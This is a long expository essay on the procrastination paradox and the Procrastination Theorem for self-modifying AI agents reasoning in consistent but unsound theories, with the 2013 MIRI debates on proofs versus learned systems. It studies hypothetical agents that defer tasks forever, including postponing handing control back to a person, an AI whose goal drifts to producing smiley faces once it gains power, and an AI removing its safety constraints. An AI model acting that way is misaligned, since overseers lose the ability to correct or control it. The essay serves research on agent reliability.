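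Suppose the agent builds the successor and the world is destroyed at step 4,000,000. A simulation of the first 4,000,001 steps would show the destruction and would give a proof of it in PA. T–0 would then prove both that the world is destroyed by that step and that it isn't. Since T–0 is consistent, the world cannot be destroyed at step 4,000,000 or at any other step. This holds even though nobody could write the simulation out in full, because consistency rules out contradictions between proofs of any length.

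The guarantee covers only errors of logic. If the program the agent uses to describe the world leaves out an asteroid, the agent may prove that the world is safe and be wrong, and a sound theory would not prevent this.

A parent can also use this theorem to trust its successor. PA can carry out the counterexample argument, so a parent that proves only that *T*′ is consistent can infer that every Π1 claim *T*′ proves is true. Fallenstein, reporting joint work with the computer scientist Paul Christiano, uses this to show that agents with Π1 goals can approve an endless line of successors without the full soundness schema. For such goals, then, the defect of T–0 is harmless, but the designer could also have avoided it, because the theories in that chain are sound.

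Suppose an agent's task is to get a button pressed within 1,000 steps, and T–0 proves that some plan will do this. If the agent followed the plan and nobody pressed the button in time, PA could prove for each of the 1,000 steps that the button was not pressed at that step. Together these facts would refute what T–0 proved, so T–0 would be inconsistent. So the plan works if T–0 is consistent. The same holds for a limit of 10¹⁰⁰ steps.

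The limit has to be an actual number. Let *m* be the smallest number that codes a contradiction in ZF, which T–0 proves to exist. If the button is connected to the search machine in place of the bell, T–0 proves that the button is pressed within about *m* steps. But no ordinary number fits the description of *m*, so the button is never pressed.

The theorem also applies to the agent's basic test, whether EU(*o*, *a*) ≥ EU(*o*, *d*), if a program can calculate both expected utilities to any desired precision in a known amount of time. The inequality then means that at every level of precision, the approximation for *a* is not below the approximation for *d* by more than the rounding error allows. This is a Π1 claim because failure at any one level would refute it. Under this condition, an agent that reasons in T–0 never accepts an action worse than its default.

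A utility meets this condition if it halves the reward for pressing the button with each step of delay. The program then only needs to simulate a certain number of steps, because whatever happens later is worth too little to matter. A utility that is 1 if the button is ever pressed and 0 if it never is does not meet the condition. However many steps the program simulates without a press, the final value could still be either, so the theorem doesn't apply to the agent's test.

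### Claims the theorem does not cover

The claim "the button is pressed at some step", with no limit on the step, is Σ1. No single step could refute it, so a consistent theory can prove it even when it is false (see the background section). An agent makes this kind of mistake when it never presses a button because it has proved that some successor will press it.

Many ordinary goals are more complex than this. "Every request gets an answer" says that for every request there is some later step at which the answer arrives. It begins with "every", like a Π1 claim, but a counterexample would be a request that never gets an answer, and confirming that would require checking infinitely many later steps. Step 3 of the proof fails here because it needs a counterexample that PA can verify. "From some point on, the reactor stays cool" has a similar problem, because each overheating rules out only the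 starting points before it. Software engineers who verify programs distinguish between safety properties, which say that something bad never happens, and liveness properties, which say that something good eventually does. Consistency is enough for safety properties that a computer can check step by step, but it does not guarantee liveness properties that have no deadline.

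## The case that the defect causes real failures

An agent whose theory is consistent but unsound can still fail at a task that has no deadline. In a line of self-modifying agents, this can start with the first one. If each agent puts off the job because it has proved that a successor will do it, the job never gets done. This is the procrastination paradox, and the case against unsound theories rests largely on it.

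### The button that nobody presses

Suppose agents 0, 1, 2 and so on take turns, one per day. Their only goal is that somebody presses a certain button at least once, and it doesn't matter who does it or when. Agent *i* reasons in T–i, the theory at position *i* in the guarded chain. Let Later(*i*) be the claim that some agent after agent *i* presses the button. All the agents run the same program:

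1. Search for a proof of Later(*i*) in T–i, up to a set length.
2. If the search finds a proof, leave the button alone and hand over to agent *i* + 1.
3. If the search finds nothing, press the button.

The program refers to a claim about agents that run the same program. Gödel's diagonalization makes this self-reference possible, much as a program can print its own source code.

The rule looks cautious, since an agent leaves the button alone only when it holds a proof that someone else will press it. But every agent finds such a proof. Agent *i* can reason in T–i as follows:

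1. Agent *i* + 1 runs the program above, so it either presses the button or finds a proof of Later(*i* + 1) in T–(i+1).
2. If it presses, then some agent after agent *i* presses, so Later(*i*) is true.
3. If it finds a proof, the soundness schema applies. A calculation shows that the number *i* codes no contradiction in ZF, so the guard drops away and T–i has the axiom "if T–(i+1) proves Later(*i* + 1), then Later(*i* + 1)". Some agent after agent *i* + 1 therefore presses, and Later(*i*) is true again.
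4. Later(*i*) holds in both cases.

The proof has the same few lines for every agent, plus a calculation that grows slowly with the number of digits in *i*. If the search limit leaves room for that, agent 0 finds its proof and does nothing, and so does every agent after it, so no agent ever presses the button.

A commenter on *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox*, a post on the Alignment Forum, compares the reasoning to an induction with no base case. Each step passes the job to the next agent, and no step establishes that any particular agent presses the button. But every line of the proof in T–i follows from the axioms, so the mistake must be in an axiom, and it is the one used in step 3. That axiom says that if T–(i+1) proves Later(*i* + 1), then Later(*i* + 1) is true. T–(i+1) does prove Later(*i* + 1), but Later(*i* + 1) is false, so the axiom is false. T–(i+1) in turn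 proves Later(*i* + 1) using a similar false axiom about T–(i+2), and so on down the chain.

The same program is safe when the agents running it have sound theories. An agent that starts at T₇ on the ladder from the background section may put the task off a few times. But any proof it relies on has a true conclusion, so if it waits, a later agent does press.

### What the agent's check lets through

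Fallenstein and Soares use the agent from the background section, which accepts a proposal only if it has a proof that the proposal is at least as good as the default. The default here is to press the button, which has an expected utility of 1. Waiting leaves the source code unchanged and puts the agent in the same situation one step later, so the expected utility of waiting equals that of whatever the next version does. If the agent can trust the next version's proofs, it can prove that this is also 1, and a proposal to wait passes the check.

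The check was supposed to ensure that the agent does no worse than its default, even if the suggester is untrustworthy. The suggester need not always propose waiting, but if it does, the agent earns 0, whereas the default earns 1 on the first day.

In their version every agent uses a single theory that contains its own soundness schema, which makes the theory inconsistent. The guarded chain shows that agents can fail even with a consistent theory. T–0 is consistent if ZF is, and its agents still wait forever.

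An agent that reasons in plain ZFC presses the button by default, because it can't prove that its successor's proofs are true and so can't justify waiting. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and warn that a good solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back. T–0 fails this requirement, because the axioms that let an agent approve its successor also let it leave pressing the button to that successor.

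### Why every such line of theories is unsound

The problem extends beyond the guarded chain. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong proved that if every theory in an infinite series extends PA and proves the soundness of the next, then all of them have only nonstandard models. Every theory in such a series is therefore unsound, because the ordinary numbers would satisfy a sound one. Yudkowsky, who wrote the result up, calls it the Procrastination Theorem. MIRI's *7 new technical reports and a new paper* (2013) announced his note together with Fallenstein's report on the chain of sound theories described earlier.

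The button story can be turned into a proof. Let S₀, S₁, S₂, … be any sequence of theories extending PA such that each contains or proves the soundness schema for the next and a program can list the sequence. Agent *i* reasons in S_i. A fixed search limit might be too short for some of these theories, so agent *i* has no limit and presses the button exactly when S_i does not prove Later(*i*). No machine could follow this rule in general, since it might search forever without learning that there is no proof. But the rule still determines whether each agent presses, which is enough for the argument.

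1. *Each S_i proves Later(i).* Reason in S_i. If agent *i* + 1 presses, Later(*i*) is true. If it doesn't, then S_(i+1) proves Later(*i* + 1). By the soundness schema Later(*i* + 1) is true, and Later(*i*) follows.
2. *Nobody presses.* Every S_i has a proof of Later(*i*), so by the rule every agent leaves the button alone.
3. *Every S_i is unsound.* Since nobody presses, Later(*i*) is false for every *i*, and S_i proves it.

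The proof does not depend on how each theory comes to prove the whole soundness schema for the next. If a designer replaces the guard with a different device and the theories still prove that schema, the same result follows.

### What the theorem requires

In the first step, S_i has to identify the theory that agent *i* + 1 uses. If a program lists the sequence, PA can prove which theory the program lists at that position. A formula of arithmetic that defines the sequence also works, provided that each theory can use it to identify the next theory and prove that theory sound. Without some definition of the sequence, the language of arithmetic can't express the rule for pressing the button.

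The theorem can fail if no program can list the sequence. Łełyk and Walsh construct descending sequences of this kind that a formula defines. For any fixed level of complexity, they find a sequence of theories that prove no false claims up to that level, and each theory proves that the next one proves none either. These results depend on how arithmetic encodes the sequence, and some encodings rule such sequences out. They also offer little to a designer, because a machine that builds its successor by running a program produces a sequence that the theorem covers.

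The proof also needs only one instance of the soundness schema for each agent, the one for the claim that a later agent presses the button. The complexity of that claim depends on the search.

- *With no search limit*, "agent *k* presses" says that no number codes a certain proof, which is a Π1 claim. Later(*i*) says that this holds for some *k* after *i*. Logicians call a claim of this form, "some number has a property that no counterexample refutes", a Σ2 claim. "From some point on, the reactor stays cool" is another example.
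- *With a search limit*, a computer can check whether agent *k* presses, so Later(*i*) is a Σ1 claim.

The first case matches a theorem that Pakhomov and Walsh prove in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis* (2018). No program can list an infinite sequence of theories that prove no false Σ2 claims and that each prove this about the next. The result needs only a fragment of PA as the base theory. They also consider theories whose language includes sets of numbers, and claims of the form "every set of whole numbers has this arithmetical property". There is no infinite sequence of such theories, definable or not, in which each theory proves no false claims of this form and proves that the same holds of the next.

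In the guarded chain, where the agents do have a search limit, trust in Σ1 claims is enough to keep them from ever pressing the button. Such trust does not always have this effect. The survey *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) reports that a program can list extensions of elementary arithmetic, a weak relative of PA, where each theory proves no false Σ1 claims and also proves that the next theory proves none.

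Agents with a search limit do press the button if they reason in such theories. An agent waits only if it has proved Later(*i*), and this is a Σ1 claim, so it is true. Hence whenever one agent waits, a later one presses. Each step of the agents' argument for waiting is as good as it was before, so the argument must fail because of its length. The proof that the next theory deserves trust must repeatedly exceed the search limit, and the agents who run out of search press the button. In the guarded chain, the proofs stay short, so this never happens.

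| What each theory proves about the next | Can a program list such theories, if each claim about the next is true? |
|---|---|
| It is consistent | Yes (Łełyk and Walsh) |
| It proves no false Σ1 claim | Yes (*On the hierarchy of natural theories*) |
| It proves no false Σ2 claim | No (Pakhomov and Walsh) |
| Its whole soundness schema | No (Yudkowsky) |

The second row gives a designer little reassurance. It shows that theories with the right property exist, and that agents using them succeed because they sometimes fail to find the argument for waiting. Speeding up the search without limit would not make those agents more reliable at pressing the button on any given day.

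### When the harm happens

As its defenders say, T–0's errors concern only the endless run, which no agent ever finishes. The theorem Later(0) is false because no agent ever presses the button, and no finite number of days without a press refutes it. But agent 0 uses this theorem on day 0, when it decides to leave the button alone, and the button is still unpressed on day 1, day 100 and day 10¹⁰⁰.

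Suppose the button releases a shipment of medicine. Patients go without it from the first day, and the harm grows each day. As with the worthless ticket in the previous section, the agent never observes anything that conflicts with its theory, which makes the failure harder to correct.

The argument from a finite universe has the same weakness, because the failure doesn't require anyone to reach the generation at which T–0 wrongly places the break in the chain. If the line stops after 1,000 generations, for a reason that the agents' axioms leave out, then 1,000 agents have waited and the button is unpressed. (Deadlines that the agents can reason about are a different matter, which a later section covers.)

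In any model of T–0, some agent *k* presses the button. This *k* can't be an ordinary number, because a finite calculation settles whether a given agent presses, and T–0 proves for each ordinary *k* that agent *k* does not press. The agent's theorem is therefore true of a press on a nonstandard day, which comes after day 1, day 2 and every other ordinary day.

This fits with the agent's other false theorem, that its line of successors will end. The last agent in the line would lack the axiom that justifies waiting. Agent 0 in effect relies on reaching such an agent, but in reality every successor has the axiom.

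Further calculation doesn't help either. Agent 0 could simulate the next million agents and find that each leaves the button alone, but it would still have the same proof as before.

### What a person sees at once

A person in agent 0's place would not need a simulation. According to one reader's comment on the Alignment Forum post, Fallenstein and Soares's 2015 report *Vingean Reflection* explains that even in an infinite setting, people see immediately that the only way to get the button pressed is to press it now. A formal model that misses this has not captured how people reason about such cases, and designers need a model that does before they can be confident in an AI system's reasoning.

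A person notices that the argument for waiting works equally well on every day, and concludes that nobody will ever press. For the guarded chain, the claim that the argument works on every day depends on the guard holding at every number, which means that ZF is consistent. T–0 can confirm the guard for any one number, but it proves that the guard fails somewhere. An agent that uses T–0 therefore accepts the argument for each day separately but rejects the claim that it works on every day.

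One participant in the Alignment Forum discussion, who had asked why the paradox is a problem at all, finds it intuitively hard to take seriously because infinite situations seem so unlikely and so many systems of reasoning give wrong answers in them. Agents with endless time do run into other puzzles. If a prize grows a little every day until someone claims it, there is no best day to claim it, since waiting one more day always gives a larger prize. A perfectly informed agent has the same difficulty, so it would be unfair to blame the agent's logic.

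The button problem is different because it has a best action, which the agent can take immediately. Pressing on day 0 fully achieves the goal, and the agent can prove this. It waits only because it has also proved, falsely, that waiting achieves the goal. Although the problem assumes an endless future, the loss comes from the false theorem.

The defect can affect ordinary tasks. If an operator asks an agent to audit its own code at some point, or to hand control back to a person eventually, without setting a date, the argument for waiting applies at every rewrite. An agent that has to answer every request sooner or later can likewise postpone each answer separately. None of these tasks is about ZF or logic, and the unsoundness enters only through the agent's trust in its successors.

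### Waiting for a contradiction in ZF

An agent that reasons in T–0 can also fail without any successors. Suppose it manages a million dollars that a donor has set aside for a hospital. It can pay the money now, or hold it until a computer searching for a contradiction in ZF halts, at which point the donor will double the gift. The agent cares about how much the hospital receives, not when.

T–0 proves that the computer will halt, so it also proves that holding the money yields two million dollars, while paying now yields one million. The agent therefore holds the money. But if ZF is consistent, the computer runs forever and the hospital gets nothing.

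An agent with a sound theory cannot prove that the computer halts, because the computer never does. If paying now is its default, it pays, because it has no proof that holding the money is at least as good. The two agents have the same goal and the same information about the donor's offer, but they act differently because one agent's theory proves a false statement about numbers.

The example depends on the agent having a choice between the two actions. If the donor ordered the agent to pay once the computer halts, a sound agent that obeyed would also wait forever, and the failure would be due to the bad order rather than to T–0. But an agent that reasons in T–0 would think such an order a good way to get the hospital its money, and might give it to a subordinate.

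This failure is easier to avoid than the one with the button. It depends on an offer that mentions ZF, or something equivalent to a contradiction in ZF, and few real decisions involve either. Someone who knew the agent's axioms could create such offers on purpose, as with the ticket, but a designer could forbid the agent to accept them. A similar ban would not work for the button, because it would have to cover every task that an agent may leave to its successors.

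### How far the lesson extends

Fallenstein and Soares think that the paradox also applies to agents that don't act on formal proofs. They point out that the informal reasoning doesn't depend on how the agent works. An agent that trusts its successor's reasoning enough can argue that the successor will either press the button or have a good reason not to, and can then leave the button alone. They also report that the paradox appears in a design that uses probabilities instead of proofs, and the Alignment Forum post derives a version with *reflective oracles*, which answer questions about machines that can themselves consult the oracle.

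The informal argument is weaker than the theorem. Under the theorem, any sequence of theories of the right kind must contain the error. The informal argument shows that an agent could reason its way into waiting forever, but it doesn't establish whether a given system would accept that reasoning. For example, an agent might trust its successors on most questions and still notice that all of them are about to postpone the same job.

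Fallenstein and Soares present their model as an idealisation, and the abstract of *Vingean Reflection* in MIRI's *New report* defends proofs only as the best formal model of abstract reasoning then available. An agent that reasons in T–0 is certain to fail whenever it follows the button program. The paradox applies only by analogy to an agent that learned its behaviour from data, so its force as a warning there depends on how closely the analogy holds.

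## The case that proofs are the wrong model for learned systems

Many people who work on machine learning reject a premise that defenders and critics of T–0 share, which is that a self-modifying agent reasons in a formal theory and builds a successor only after proving something about it. A learned system, whose behaviour comes from training on data, has no list of axioms and checks no proofs before it changes. Only a theory can be unsound, so on this view the defect in T–0 has little bearing on the systems that companies build.

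### Change without proof

A neural network stores what it has learned in numbers called weights. Training repeatedly makes small adjustments to the weights to reduce a measured error, and nobody proves that the adjusted network can be trusted. No step relies on a soundness schema, so Löb's theorem is not an obstacle and the designer has no reason to want a chain like T–0.

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student in machine learning, raised this point in the comments on Yudkowsky's post *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013), which announced the draft paper containing the guarded chain. He found MIRI's general picture of AI mostly reasonable but thought it separated self-modification too sharply from everything else, since almost any form of learning is self-modification. He doubted that an AI would need, or could find, a proof of safety for each change. He also expected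 practical probabilistic reasoning to work locally, without evaluating itself as a whole, which would avoid most of the problems with self-reference. He admitted that this was a vague intuition.

Current systems fit his description. The 2026 survey *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* reports that language models routinely train on data they generated and rewrite their own scaffolding, the code that gives a model its tools and instructions.

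One reply is that these changes are the wrong kind. Yudkowsky distinguishes learning something new within a fixed algorithm from changing the algorithm, where a mistake can alter what the system pursues from then on. Another participant in the thread contrasts a chess program that tunes its own settings, which does not think about its future, with a more sophisticated agent that would. Such an agent might gather information, for example, because it expects its later self to make better decisions with it. It needs some grounds, not necessarily a proof, for expecting its later self to reason well. On this view, the question of trust still matters for learned systems, but the reply does not show that Löb's theorem applies to them.

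The philosopher Nick Beckstead asked for a plausible case in which the Löbian obstacle would cause problems for a real machine. He thought it mattered only when an agent compares basic standards of reasoning, not when it builds better arms, faster computers or better search algorithms. Humans also seem to manage without solving it, so he expected ordinary AI development to overcome it too. A defender of the research answered that the same argument would have discouraged early logicians from formalising proof, since people already reasoned well without it. The defender added that using probabilities weakens the impossibility results but does not prove that self-trust is possible.

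Beckstead did not accept the parallel. He was claiming only that AI developers would get past the obstacle somehow, not that their machines would do it as humans do. The defender agreed that nobody expects a disaster merely because an AI could not handle Löb's theorem, but he hoped that people who understood this kind of reasoning would be better at predicting how the machines they built would behave.

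### One model among ten billion

Jonah Sinick, a commenter with a background in mathematics, objected to modeling a self-improving AI as an agent that proves theorems. One could also describe it as a chess program that adjusts its own weights, or as something like the Chinese economy, which improves itself without any central reasoner. Each description suggests different dangers and precautions. If there were 10¹⁰ such models, all about equally likely, safety research on any one of them would almost certainly be wasted.

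Sinick guessed that the first general AI would resemble a human mind, with many interacting specialised modules and no mathematically defined goal. He also thought researchers needed experiments to narrow the possibilities. The first bridge designers faced trillions of combinations of materials and shapes, and discovering that one material was too weak ruled out every design that used it. He proposed waiting until the likely form of advanced AI became clearer.

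Yudkowsky replied that this argument would prove too much, because it would also make all earlier AI research useless. Every program is different, but ideas carry over from one to the next. He said he would welcome a paper about an economy that builds another economy while keeping the same basic prices, because it would show another way for goals to survive self-modification. He thought even a failed formalism helps if it lets people say exactly what it cannot do. His example was the separation between a suggester and a proof checker, which works for proofs because a proof stays valid when an agent learns more, whereas a probability can fall with new evidence.

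Sinick's estimate depends on the assumption that work on one model has no value for the others. That assumption is too strong, since any agent that hands over a task without predicting what its successor will do has to trust the successor in some way. But Yudkowsky's reply does not show which results carry over. The need for trust carries over to a learned system, but the guarded chain does not, because it consists entirely of formal theories and a learned system need not contain any.

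### The chess analogy

The researchers behind the chain never claimed that their model was realistic. Yudkowsky calls the paper "very far off from how a realistic AI would work" but defends it by comparing it to a description of perfect chess play with unlimited computing power. Such a description is far from a working chess computer, but he argues that someone who cannot give it is confused about the game and has no hope of building a good program with limited power. Likewise, he argues, a designer who cannot solve the simple problem of trusting a successor, even assuming unlimited computing power, is very far from building a stable self-modifying AI.

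Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, support the analogy with the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position the way each step in a calculation follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that works through the tree of possible moves and replies and traces the results back to the current position. Nobody can build the full tree, but chess programmers needed the idea before they could explain why their shortcuts should work.

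Yudkowsky admits he cannot be certain the comparison holds. Chess has fixed rules and an agreed definition of winning, and Shannon's ideal player uses both. Nobody has an equally clear definition of a trustworthy successor, so a formal model may leave out the part that matters most. Soares and Fallenstein also acknowledge that applications have often come before theory, and they argue for theory first only where mistakes could kill people.

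Even if the analogy holds, it is a reason to study the guarded chain, not to build an agent that uses it. Shannon's ideal player is impractical but plays correctly, whereas an agent with T–0 never presses the button even with unlimited computing power, so it does not solve the unbounded problem.

### What MIRI's critics asked in 2013

In October 2013 Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, to question their strategy. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, joined him. MIRI (2014) published a transcript.

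Steinhardt was not convinced that designers had to build in safety from the start. He thought that the more technical research they had done on safety, the later they could add it. Amodei asked whether it would be unsafe for a larger AI to include a vision system trained by statistical methods, whose inner workings nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky said he would basically be happy to include one if its learning algorithm was well understood and it made no decisions. He wanted strictness for the parts that choose actions or control self-modification. So the proof model was meant to cover only a core that decides what changes to make, not a whole learned system.

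They disagreed most about what testing can establish. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee to mean exactly what it states. If 1,000 independent draws from a barrel produced no failures, he would trust the next draw too, provided it came from the same mixture. But a system that becomes far more capable is no longer drawing from the same barrel. He imagined an AI that makes people happy because it can make them smile only by pleasing them. It passes 10,000 tests, then gains the power to produce smiley faces directly and stops making anyone happy.

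Steinhardt and Amodei thought this AI was implausibly brittle. Steinhardt said that the world changes all the time, so a system that could not cope with change would fail long before it became dangerous. Amodei suggested that many potentially dangerous AIs might fail for this reason before they became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that experience corrects false beliefs but not bad goals. An AI that thinks objects fall upward soon runs into trouble, but one whose goal has shifted can still achieve the new goal.

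Karnofsky agreed that the philosophical problems needed solutions but expected later researchers to have better tools, because they could experiment on more advanced AI. Amodei summed up the dispute as a choice between responding to complexity by trying harder for formal guarantees or by moving towards statistical ones. Yudkowsky added that he wanted theorems about the agent's reasoning, such as a proof that a change would not be expected to make its probabilistic judgements worse, rather than theorems about the outside world, which logic describes badly.

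### How small risks add up

The main argument for proofs concerns what happens over many modifications. Suppose each one carries an independent risk *p* of ruining the system for good. The chance of getting through *n* modifications without a failure is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each modification has an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of going wrong, the chance that 10,000 modifications all go right is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 100,000 modifications, it falls to about 1 in 22,000. A check that works very well for a single change therefore can't be relied on over a long enough series of changes.

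Yudkowsky wanted a method that would allow a billion modifications. For a 99% chance that none of them fails, each could have a failure risk of at most about 1 in 100 billion. Testing can hardly establish a risk that low. By the usual statistical rule, showing with 95% confidence that a risk is below *p* takes about 3/*p* trials without a failure, or 300 billion here. The trials would also have to be run in conditions like those in which the system will later work.

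Fallenstein asked Steinhardt to imagine a computer emulation of Steinhardt's own brain that tries to become superintelligent through billions of mostly small changes while keeping its values. The emulation uses careful human reasoning to decide which changes are safe. Fallenstein expected it to break, end up with different values, or realize that it could not be confident enough and refuse most of the changes. Formal proof was the only way Fallenstein knew for a human mind to become confident enough. A convincing account of how the emulation could succeed with ordinary reasoning would have changed Fallenstein's mind about the importance of the Löbian obstacle.

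Steinhardt proposed a more modest use of proofs, in which the system picks only replacements that are easy to check. It could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups and list every way the new program might move between them. A computer can then answer questions about the program's behaviour by searching this finite diagram. Software engineers already verify fairly complex programs with such methods.

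Fallenstein replied that this works only for a program the checker can understand. The first AI in a long line cannot examine the millionth, so it has to trust its successors' proofs, and Löb's theorem applies again.

### When the risks do not compound

The 37% figure depends on two assumptions, that the risks stay the same size and that they are independent.

Sinick questioned the first. If the risks at successive modifications are 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and so on, the total risk is at most their sum, about 1.1%. An endless line of successors would then probably never fail. But the risks have to shrink quickly. Suppose the risk at modification *n* is 1 in (*n* + 100), which starts just below 1% and approaches zero. The chance of no failure in *n* modifications is then 100/(*n* + 100), which is only about 1% after 10,000.

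Another participant asked why the risks should shrink. Sinick pointed to the Chinese economy, whose growth had become steadier over time, and expected AI to stabilise in the same way. Yudkowsky expected the opposite, because becoming superintelligent would change conditions that had stayed constant in earlier tests. Neither had measurements of real systems that would settle the question.

Whether failures are independent matters just as much. Suppose all the modifications pass through one checker, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a flaw that makes every modification fail, and that nothing else can make one fail. Each modification is then as risky as in the first calculation, but the chance of no failure is 99.99% however many there are.

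Steinhardt suggested looking for statistical methods that tie failures together in this way, and had in mind martingales, random processes whose expected next value equals their present value. Fallenstein worked out what this might mean. Let *X* be a measure of the AI's quality between 0 and 1, where 0 stands for a catastrophe from which it never recovers. Suppose the AI accepts only modifications that don't lower the expected value of *X*. The expected value at any later time is then at least the starting value. Since *X* is never more than 1 and is 0 after a catastrophe, its expected value is at most the probability that no catastrophe has happened. An AI that starts at 0.99 therefore has at least a 99% chance of never having a catastrophe.

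Fallenstein thought that this mostly restated the problem, because it gives no way to find such a measure or keep its expected value up. A calculation supports this. If each modification has a 1 in 10,000 chance of sending *X* to 0, each successful one must raise *X* slightly to compensate. Starting from 0.99, *X* reaches its ceiling of 1 after 100 modifications, and the rule then forbids any more at that level of risk. So the rule does not make a constant risk safe. Steinhardt agreed that the proposal rephrased the problem but thought the rephrasing useful, since it suggests that an AI should take a risk only when it expects to learn something that reduces later risks.

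Proofs are another way to tie failures together. As Yudkowsky puts it, they are as strong as their axioms, and if the axioms are true, they add no significant independent risk at each step. A thousand proofs from the same axioms involve one bet on those axioms, not a thousand. (Errors in the hardware that runs the checker could still add up, so engineers would have to keep them rare by other means.)

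An unsound theory does not meet Yudkowsky's condition, because some of its axioms are false. For a Π1 goal, however, T–0 only has to be consistent. The whole line of agents relies on that one assumption, so the risk does not compound and the argument for proofs survives. For a task with no deadline, the shared axioms make the agents fail together, and the chance that at least one of them presses the button does not grow with their number. The compounding argument is therefore a good reason to want proofs from true axioms, but it does not support T–0 for every goal.

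### Keeping the learning rule fixed

A designer can also avoid the problem of self-trust by limiting what the system may change. Abram Demski, a former MIRI researcher, invited others to work on the problem in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024). A commenter proposed a system whose learning algorithm would never change, though the skills and knowledge it produces could become very powerful. The system would never have to approve a new learning algorithm, and the designers could look for an argument that the fixed one leads to good behaviour. The commenter put current deep learning in this category.

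Demski replied that a fixed algorithm doesn't guarantee fixed behaviour. When designers don't understand what a system has learned, they can't rule out that it contains an agent with its own views about self-improvement. Studying what the algorithm would eventually settle on doesn't help much, because interesting systems take too long to settle. The commenter thought that good enough guarantees for the whole system would keep any such inner agent contained, but agreed that people are far from being able to give them.

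Demski also argues that self-trust matters even if the designers never intend to let the AI modify itself. If the AI would remove its safety constraints given the chance, the designers have to make sure it never gets one.

Some recent designs do keep most of the system fixed. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), for example, allows changes only to a small component and the supporting code around a frozen model, and tests each change against a fixed limit on errors. The drawback is that its tests can only select among behaviours the frozen model already produces.

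### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Since 2013, events have favoured the critics' view of what advanced AI would look like. In the conversation with Steinhardt, Yudkowsky suggested that neural networks had lost out to other methods, and Steinhardt objected that they were "the hottest thing around". The leading AI systems are now built on neural networks. Muehlhauser had come closer to this outcome when he said that the fastest route to general AI was probably a massive patchwork of machine learning and narrow algorithms. He saw this as a reason to work on safer designs, so the success of machine learning does not refute MIRI's argument for them.

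Demski no longer pursues the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks that results about probabilities can be strong enough and need fewer suspicious-looking solutions, and he would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than prove that each action is safe. He still thinks that when one agent can justifiably trust another is a central question for AI safety. But of the people who had worked on the problem, he knew of nobody else who still did.

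The question has also become more practical. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* cites an Anthropic essay that describes a shift from humans writing all the code to AI agents delegating work to other agents. In June 2026, a post about the safety of continual learning, in which a system keeps learning while in use, linked to Yudkowsky's 2013 announcement.

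## Do finite lives, deadlines or short proofs remove the failure?

The Procrastination Theorem, which Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong proved and Yudkowsky wrote up, concerns an infinite series of theories. The agents in the button story never run out of successors, but any real line of agents will. In the Alignment Forum discussion of the paradox, one participant asked whether agents could keep passing a task on forever in real life, and whether doing so ever leads to a bad action in a finite setting. Another argued that the trouble arises only when the relation between agents and successors is not *well-founded*, which means that some line of handovers never ends. If every line ends, this participant claimed, some agent presses the button, whether the line ends because the universe is finite or because the first agent designed it to end. Others still held that a model of good reasoning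 should handle endless cases correctly.

The button case answers much of this question, because an end that the agents can reason about has a different effect from one that plays no part in their reasoning.

### Four versions of the button

In each version, the agents still reason in the guarded chain, and an agent waits only if it can prove that a later agent will achieve the goal. The versions differ in how the line of agents ends and how the designer words the goal.

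Suppose the agents' description of the line says that agent 999 is the last. To leave the button alone, agent 999 would need a proof that a later agent in the line presses it. T–999 proves that no later agent exists, and T–999 is consistent, so agent 999 finds no such proof and presses. Agent 998 can work this out in advance. It knows that agent 999 will either press or have a proof that a later agent presses. By the soundness schema such a proof would be correct, but no later agent exists, so agent 999 must press. Agent 998 therefore waits, and by the same reasoning so do all the agents before it.

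Here the forum participant is right. Every proof in the line has a true conclusion, because "some agent from 1 to 999 presses" is a bounded claim and a consistent theory proves no false bounded claims. But no agent presses the button until the last possible day. If the button releases medicine, the patients wait 999 days for it, and if a fire destroys the machine on day 500, they never get it.

Suppose the line is endless but the goal is "somebody presses by day 30". Agent *i* may wait only if it can prove that some agent after it presses no later than day 30. Agent 30 cannot prove this, so it presses. The agents therefore meet the deadline, even though they use the same unsound theories as before. It is enough that the number of days left for waiting falls by one each day and cannot go below zero, so the relation between agents and successors does not have to be well-founded.

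In another version, the agents' axioms describe an endless line and the goal is that somebody presses the button at some time. The owner switches the machine off after 1,000 days without telling the agents. By then, 1,000 agents have each found the short proof that a later agent will press, and each has waited. The line was finite, so the relation between agents and successors was well-founded, but nobody pressed the button. A finite universe therefore does not guarantee a press, because the real length of the line affects the agents' decisions only if it appears in their axioms.

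A defender of T–0 could fairly blame part of this failure on the agents' inaccurate description of the world, in which the line goes on forever. Agents on the ladder of sound theories can also fail if the owner switches them off while they are still putting the task off. But they put it off only a few times, so they fail only if the line is very short, whereas agents in the guarded chain fail however long it is.

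In the final case, the switch-off is still a surprise, but the goal is worded as "somebody presses before the machine stops". Let *K* be the last day the machine runs. The agents know from their axioms that *K* exists and has not passed, but the axioms set no upper limit on it. To justify waiting, agent 0 would have to prove that a later agent presses by day *K*. Its axioms don't rule out that *K* is day 0, in which case no later agent could press in time. So agent 0 has no such proof, and it presses on day 0.

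In this version, the soundness schema should let agent 0 trust agent 1's theorems only on the condition that agent 1 runs. Agent 1's axioms include the statement that agent 1 is running, since it could not reason otherwise. If agent 0 accepted all of agent 1's theorems unconditionally, it would conclude that the machine will run tomorrow and so rule out that *K* is today.

| What the agents' axioms say about the end | Goal | Result |
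|---|---|---|
| Agent 999 is the last | A press at some time | Agents 0 to 998 wait and agent 999 presses |
| The line never ends | A press by day 30 | Agents 0 to 29 wait and agent 30 presses |
| The line never ends, but in fact it stops after 1,000 days | A press at some time | All 1,000 agents wait and nobody presses |
| The line ends on an unknown day | A press before the end | Agent 0 presses on day 0 |

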